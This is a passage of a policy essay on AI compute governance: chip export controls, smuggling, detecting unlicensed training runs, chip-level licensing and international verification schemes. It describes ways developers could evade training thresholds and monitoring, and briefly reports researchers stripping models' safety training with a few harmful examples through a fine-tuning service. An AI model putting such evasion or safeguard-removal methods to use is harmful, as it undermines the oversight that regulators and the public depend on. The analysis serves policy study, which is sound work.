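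The approvals may serve other purposes, since a licensed buyer has told the authorities who it is and accepted conditions, and the sale earns money for an American company. The Royal African Company sold licences to interlopers for similar reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales make enforcement harder and help China develop better frontier models.

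### Slowing competitors or creating new ones

Supporters of the controls can point to how Chinese companies have got round them. Renting chips in Malaysia costs more than owning them in China, and paying a smuggler is expensive and risky. Companies would do neither if domestic chips were just as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip bans were.

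Critics can point to the same activity as evidence that the controls have gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the 2022 rules did not fully account for how much a developer could achieve with large numbers of weaker chips. The rules also relied heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale.

The critics' more serious point is that the controls may strengthen China's domestic chip production. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres, which is less advanced. Chinese companies that cannot count on Nvidia for chips have a reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its own.

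Suppose a unit of computing power costs a Chinese company 100 with Nvidia chips and 180 with Huawei chips, which also use more electricity. With no controls, the company buys from Nvidia. If weak enforcement raises the cost with smuggled Nvidia chips to 150, it still buys Nvidia. If strict enforcement raises that cost to 200, it switches to Huawei. Better enforcement against smugglers can therefore speed up the switch to domestic chips, the opposite of what critics usually expect from a leaky system.

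The switch also depends on whether Huawei can produce enough chips. China has had trouble making advanced processors and high-speed memory in large numbers, partly because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. If Chinese factories are already selling everything they can make, more demand will mainly raise their prices in the short run. The higher profits may pay for new factories later.

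China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before October 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened without the controls, though nobody can measure how much. The two readings are partly compatible, because the controls can slow Chinese developers for several years and leave them with a stronger domestic supplier afterwards. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a licensing regime meant to gain time for safety work, but it is a poor one for a country that hopes to keep its lead permanently.

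The controls are also much better at limiting how much computing power developers have than at limiting how they use it. BIS can refuse to license a cluster for a Chinese company, but it cannot require a safety test for a model that the company trains on Huawei chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and then published the weights for anyone to use.

### How China and the five countries have responded

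China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, discouraged companies from buying some of them, and reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. The last measure guarantees customers for Huawei whether or not Washington grants licences. A home state can therefore use an enforcing state's restrictions to help its own industry.

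The five newly covered countries have more mixed interests, because they want both data centres and good relations with the United States. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits in July 2025 for re-exporting American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Both disclosures could help investigators, since a company cannot easily hide the electricity that thousands of chips consume.

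Singapore prosecuted three men for fraud in 2025, alleging that they deceived suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its government says it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Because fraud is a crime under Singapore's own law, the charges let it help the United States without accepting that American regulations apply on its territory. Other home states could cooperate in the same way where the evasion depended on deception.

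The November rule gives all five countries further reasons to help. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. These threats put real pressure on economies that sell a lot to the United States. Antigua's dispute over gambling showed that a small country can do little in return.

The exemption for American companies may cause resentment. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without the new destination licence if its supplier files reports, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply. BIS can justify the difference because it has far more power over Microsoft than over a Malaysian company if something goes wrong. But the rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and a government that sees it as protectionism will be less willing to search warehouses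 on America's behalf.

### Nvidia and Congress

The November rule and the Megaspeed case have shifted more of the enforcement work to Nvidia. Bessent asked on television whether the company had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance and national security. According to Free Press Journal, Nvidia reinstated Huang after President Trump expressed support and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no security risk. Its shares rose more than 30% that day.

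The committee could improve Nvidia's checks, especially if it can stop a large sale. But its members will still work for a company that profits from selling chips, and the Megaspeed deals show how large the temptation can be. The government has a conflict too, because it wants Nvidia both to sell American technology around the world and to turn buyers away.

Congress is considering two main chip bills. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the doubt about whether BIS can regulate cloud access. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for exported chips to help detect diversion. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He argued that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips abroad.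 Chipmakers have an interest in avoiding the cost, but foreign customers may well hesitate to buy chips they suspect another government can monitor.

Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The November rule would then still depend on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the 90-day deadline for data centres would arrive in February with BIS's authority still unsettled.

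## Detecting unlicensed AI training and binding other states

The chip controls limit how much computing power a foreign developer can buy or rent. They do little to stop a developer that already has enough chips from starting a training run without the licence another state requires. The enforcing state has to detect the run, and then needs some way to make the developer's home state act.

### What a large run leaves to be seen

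A training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 fast chips for 100 days. The developer has to buy or rent the chips, house, power and cool them, and hire people who know how to use them, all of which leaves evidence.

Chip sales leave records, but those records alone cannot rule out a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace the owners of many of the other chips, which would leave around a million with no known owner, more than thirty times as many as the run needs.

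Power and cooling are harder to disguise. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling equipment of a much bigger one. An analyst can therefore search satellite images for buildings with more cooling equipment than is normal for their size. One program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

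The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the training compute each cluster could supply, under the same assumptions as the earlier examples.

| H100 chips | Power | Operations in 100 days | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
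| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column cover data centres of every kind, most of which never train an AI model. The count for the largest sites is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese and company-owned ones.

Staff are another source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If a dozen well-known researchers stop publishing and move to the same town, their colleagues will probably notice. A smaller project needs fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

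These limits apply to clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an enforcer cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Their 10 MW limit is based on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

They estimate the size at which each method fails, not the odds of finding a hidden project. Several weak methods together can still have a good chance of finding one. Suppose, using invented figures, that satellites have a 50% chance of finding a site, electricity records 40% and informants 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance of detection is 79%. The real chance would be lower, because one precaution can defeat several methods. For example, a cluster inside a large factory is harder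 to spot both from above and in the electricity records.

Detection is easier when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company already records who used how many and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. False alarms are also a problem when few jobs are training runs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

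### How falling costs erode a threshold

If better training methods divide the compute needed by r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ rᵗ operations in t years. If r is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of the historical rate that range from 3 to 60 times a year. The difference is enormous after only two years:

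| Fall in compute needed each year | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

The top of the range is hard to believe as a lasting general rate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold each year, three years later a developer could have trained an equally good model on a single chip in about three days. The compute needed for some particular abilities may have fallen that quickly, but the general rate is probably much lower.

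Even if the compute needed for a given training run falls by a factor of 3 a year, detection soon gets harder. After about a year, 10,000 chips could do in 100 days what takes 29,000 now, and satellites start to miss clusters of that size. After about three years, 1,000 chips would be enough. The enforcer would then have to watch thousands of sites instead of hundreds, with much less to see at each one. On a fixed budget, it would catch a smaller share of offenders.

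Someone with 800 chips may match today's leading models in two years, but the best developers will have better models by then. Matching today's models therefore matters little if the licence is meant to protect a country's lead. It matters much more if the licence is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, because a model that can help design a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models exist.

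One answer is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American threshold but not lower it. But a lower threshold brings in more developers with harmless models, who will question the need for a licence.

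Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training cheaper. They admit that this is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep a threshold useful for decades. In the United States, such restrictions would raise severe forms of the First Amendment problems that come with licensing research.

### Ways around a licence for training

A developer can also divide one training run among several sites, each too small to need a licence. This used to be impractical because the chips had to communicate constantly, but newer methods require much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

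This is still far from a frontier run, since the model with 400 billion parameters in the earlier example is 40 times as large. Barnett suggests states could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He accepts that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

A developer can avoid most of the training through distillation, which reproduces much of a larger model's behaviour by training a smaller model on its answers. A compute threshold covers only the operations used to train the smaller model, although the larger one supplied most of the ability. The larger model's owner can watch for customers who request unusually many answers, but some of them will be ordinary businesses. Ansari also lists further training of an existing model and letting a finished model work longer on each answer, both of which can improve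 results without a large new training run.

Open weights cause the greatest difficulty. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a training licence. To control such a model, a state would have to license its use as well as its training, and police small clusters that look like ordinary office equipment.

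All these methods are easier to use when nobody checks the compute figures that developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify those figures.

### Whether restricting open weights makes people safer

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that stopping developers from publishing the weights of powerful models may do more harm than good. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 have centres with suitable chips. Organisations elsewhere often have to choose between running a small open-weight model on their own computers and sending their data abroad. If a government takes away the open-weight model without providing a good alternative, Gomes expects many of these organisations to turn to unauthorised copies or to foreign providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less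 of what they do.

He adds that restriction does not address a weakness that closed models share. Researchers removed models' safety training with as few as ten harmful examples. One was a closed OpenAI model, which they altered through the company's own customisation service for less than $0.20.

Gambling regulators face a similar problem when strict limits send heavy gamblers to casinos that ignore the rules. But Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. Chip smuggling shows that a restriction can push some trade underground, but not that the smaller hidden trade is more dangerous than a large open one would have been.

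The comparison with closed models also leaves out what happens after someone finds the flaw. A company running a closed model can screen its customers' training examples and fix the model, but a publisher of open weights can do neither for copies already downloaded.

Gomes's argument is most convincing for models that many people need and few could seriously misuse. For a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, a state might reasonably accept being unable to monitor some users if far fewer people had access overall. He prefers to let weights circulate and put safeguards in the chips that run them, which depends on technology that nobody has finished building.

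### A licence built into the chip

Engineers have proposed chips that check for a licence themselves. One design that Ansari describes would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip. The key lets the chip recognise the authority's digital signature but does not let anyone forge it.
2. The chip produces a random number, which its owner sends to the authority.
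3. The authority signs a permit containing that number and a limited allowance of use. The owner cannot use an old permit again, because the chip produces a new number each time.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until it has used up the allowance.

Without a new permit, the chip could stop working. In another scheme that Ansari describes, it would run at 1% of its normal performance, so a 100-day training run would take more than 27 years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the chip could instead return to a basic set of permitted uses, such as running an approved model or working in a small cluster. This would protect owners from an authority that abused its power, but a mistake in the basic rules would be very hard to correct.

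The expiry date is essential because an owner could block a command to switch the chip off but gains nothing by blocking a renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusing to renew as the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. It would also remove most of the work of enforcement, because an unlicensed owner's chips would stop being useful without the authority having to trace him, win a court order and collect a fine.

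The hardest question is who issues the permits. If only the US government issued them, every data centre in Malaysia would depend on American goodwill each time its permits ran out. Ansari thinks many states would find that unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share the power. If a permit from any one of them were enough, developers would go to the most lenient, as online casinos went to Malta. If all of them had to sign, any one could shut down a rival's industry by refusing. A majority rule avoids both problems but still requires each state to trust the others with control over its computers.

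In an April 2026 review, Ansari rates hardware-enforced licences as plausible but notes that no working prototypes exist. Nvidia's H100 already has secret keys and can prove which software it is running, though its protected mode does not cover training across many chips. Engineers would also need an enclosure that destroys the keys if opened and can withstand a prolonged attack by a government laboratory.

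Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, plus another four years for chips with it to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. If training costs fall by a factor of three each year, then after five and a half years about 70 chips could do what takes 29,000 today. New chips would enforce the licence in a cluster of any size, but 70 old ones without the mechanism would be easy to obtain and hard to police. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, though the owners would still have to hand those chips over (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

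Checking a chip's location would be simpler and could be possible sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These location checks would help investigators find smuggled chips but would not show what the chips were doing.

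Even a perfect mechanism could not detect a user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip does the same calculations whether its owner is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

### Checking another state's data centres

A government that restricts its own developers will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states track chips rather than rely on searching for secret buildings, partly because so few companies make the chips. Each state would declare its chips, foreign inspectors would count them and install cameras, and monitors at the factories would track new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this tracking worked, hidden clusters would be a problem mainly at the start, because no new chips could reach them.

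Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. One method is to account for computing as a bank accounts for money. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to use in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what 7.1 million of them were for, the remaining 100,000 could supply at most about 1.4 × 10²³ operations at the usual efficiency, which is too few for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. But the same gap every month would come to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so inspectors have to add up small discrepancies over time and across sites.

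Inspectors could check the accounts by rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs. Neither side would want to reveal its models, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but cannot easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable with enough political will. When they wrote, most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further research, but they expected physical access to make up for much of the missing technology.

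Arms control is a somewhat encouraging precedent for inspections. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Belfield adds that Soviet objections to inspections had blocked earlier agreements, and that the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. A state has a better excuse to keep inspectors away from AI chips in a military data centre than from nuclear missiles, which inspectors can count, because the chips may be doing secret work unrelated to the agreement.

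States are more likely to keep to the agreement if inspectors notice violations quickly. Petrie and colleagues tested this with a simple game-theory model. In a rough version, the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or causing a catastrophe is worth zero. If a state that cheats has a 75% chance of winning, and racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is barely better than complying. If faster detection cuts the chance of winning to 50%, cheating is worth only 0.68. The result depends on leaders believing in the danger, because a state that sees no risk of catastrophe and values victory highly will still want to cheat.

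### Chip access for members and penalties for outsiders

Belfield proposes four institutions that would reinforce each other:

1. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance, and might later require approval for them.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and check that national regulators applied them.
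3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states that met those standards import large numbers of advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together in a joint project.

Chip access is the main incentive. Belfield argues that a state could not join, stock up and leave, because developers need new chips every few years. He acknowledges that exclusion would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. Excluded states might also resent the agreement as unfair because it allows only some states to have the technology.

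The incentive should work well on states that want large data centres and cannot make the chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It is much weaker for China, which is building its own chip industry. Belfield expects the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. He also assumes that frontier models will keep needing ever more compute, and says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

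Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, propose an international agreement to halt the development of such AI instead of licensing it. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have banned the training run for DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility; 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

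Scher and colleagues include both the United States and China because neither can achieve much alone. They estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Outsiders would therefore face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If a state kept developing superintelligence anyway, members could take further steps to disrupt the project, which Barnett says might mean military force in extreme cases. A threat of force is believable against a small country with one large data centre, but much less so against a nuclear power. Members would probably have to offer a powerful outsider something it wanted, as Britain did to get the Ostend Company closed.

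The United States and China are far from such an agreement. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. In August 2026 Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to agree to intrusive inspections. He recommended that the two countries start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and what their models can do.

### Whether governments are losing the ability to act

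Barnett, who also works at MIRI, claims that by the time governments decide to restrain AI, they could have lost the ability to do so. He cites cheaper and more widely distributed training. Chips are also spreading to more countries and smaller buyers, and smuggled chips leave few records. Voters and businesses may come to depend on AI and oppose any limit on it, while AI companies gain more money for lobbying.

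He worries most about someone creating a dangerous model, because nobody could then prove it was gone. Developers make many copies of the weights during ordinary training, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, the capacity of a cheap portable drive. If the model could do AI research itself, rules that restricted human researchers would also become much less effective.

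Some of these changes are reversible. A government that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a serious accident. But Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo an algorithmic discovery or recall published weights.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the best reason to doubt that time is running out for every method of enforcement. They expect chip tracking to keep working as the threshold falls, because each new chip comes from one of a few known factories and inspectors can follow it whether it ends up in a cluster of 100,000 chips or 100. Meanwhile, untracked chips age and fail. A government that began tracking in 2030 could therefore still supervise most of the world's computing power a few years later.

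Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. They are right if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from everyone, because falling costs make even a small, old cluster more useful each year. The share matters more if the aim is to control who leads the industry, and in that case governments probably have more time than Barnett fears.

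Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return, which he sees as a reason to act early. This uncertainty also makes his warning hard to test, since someone could make the same argument in any year before the ability was clearly lost.

Most of what he recommends now would also be useful under an ordinary licensing law. Tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report what their models can do make an unlicensed training run easier to find. His advice to keep chip production concentrated in a few countries has a bigger drawback, because it would require every other country to depend on them indefinitely.
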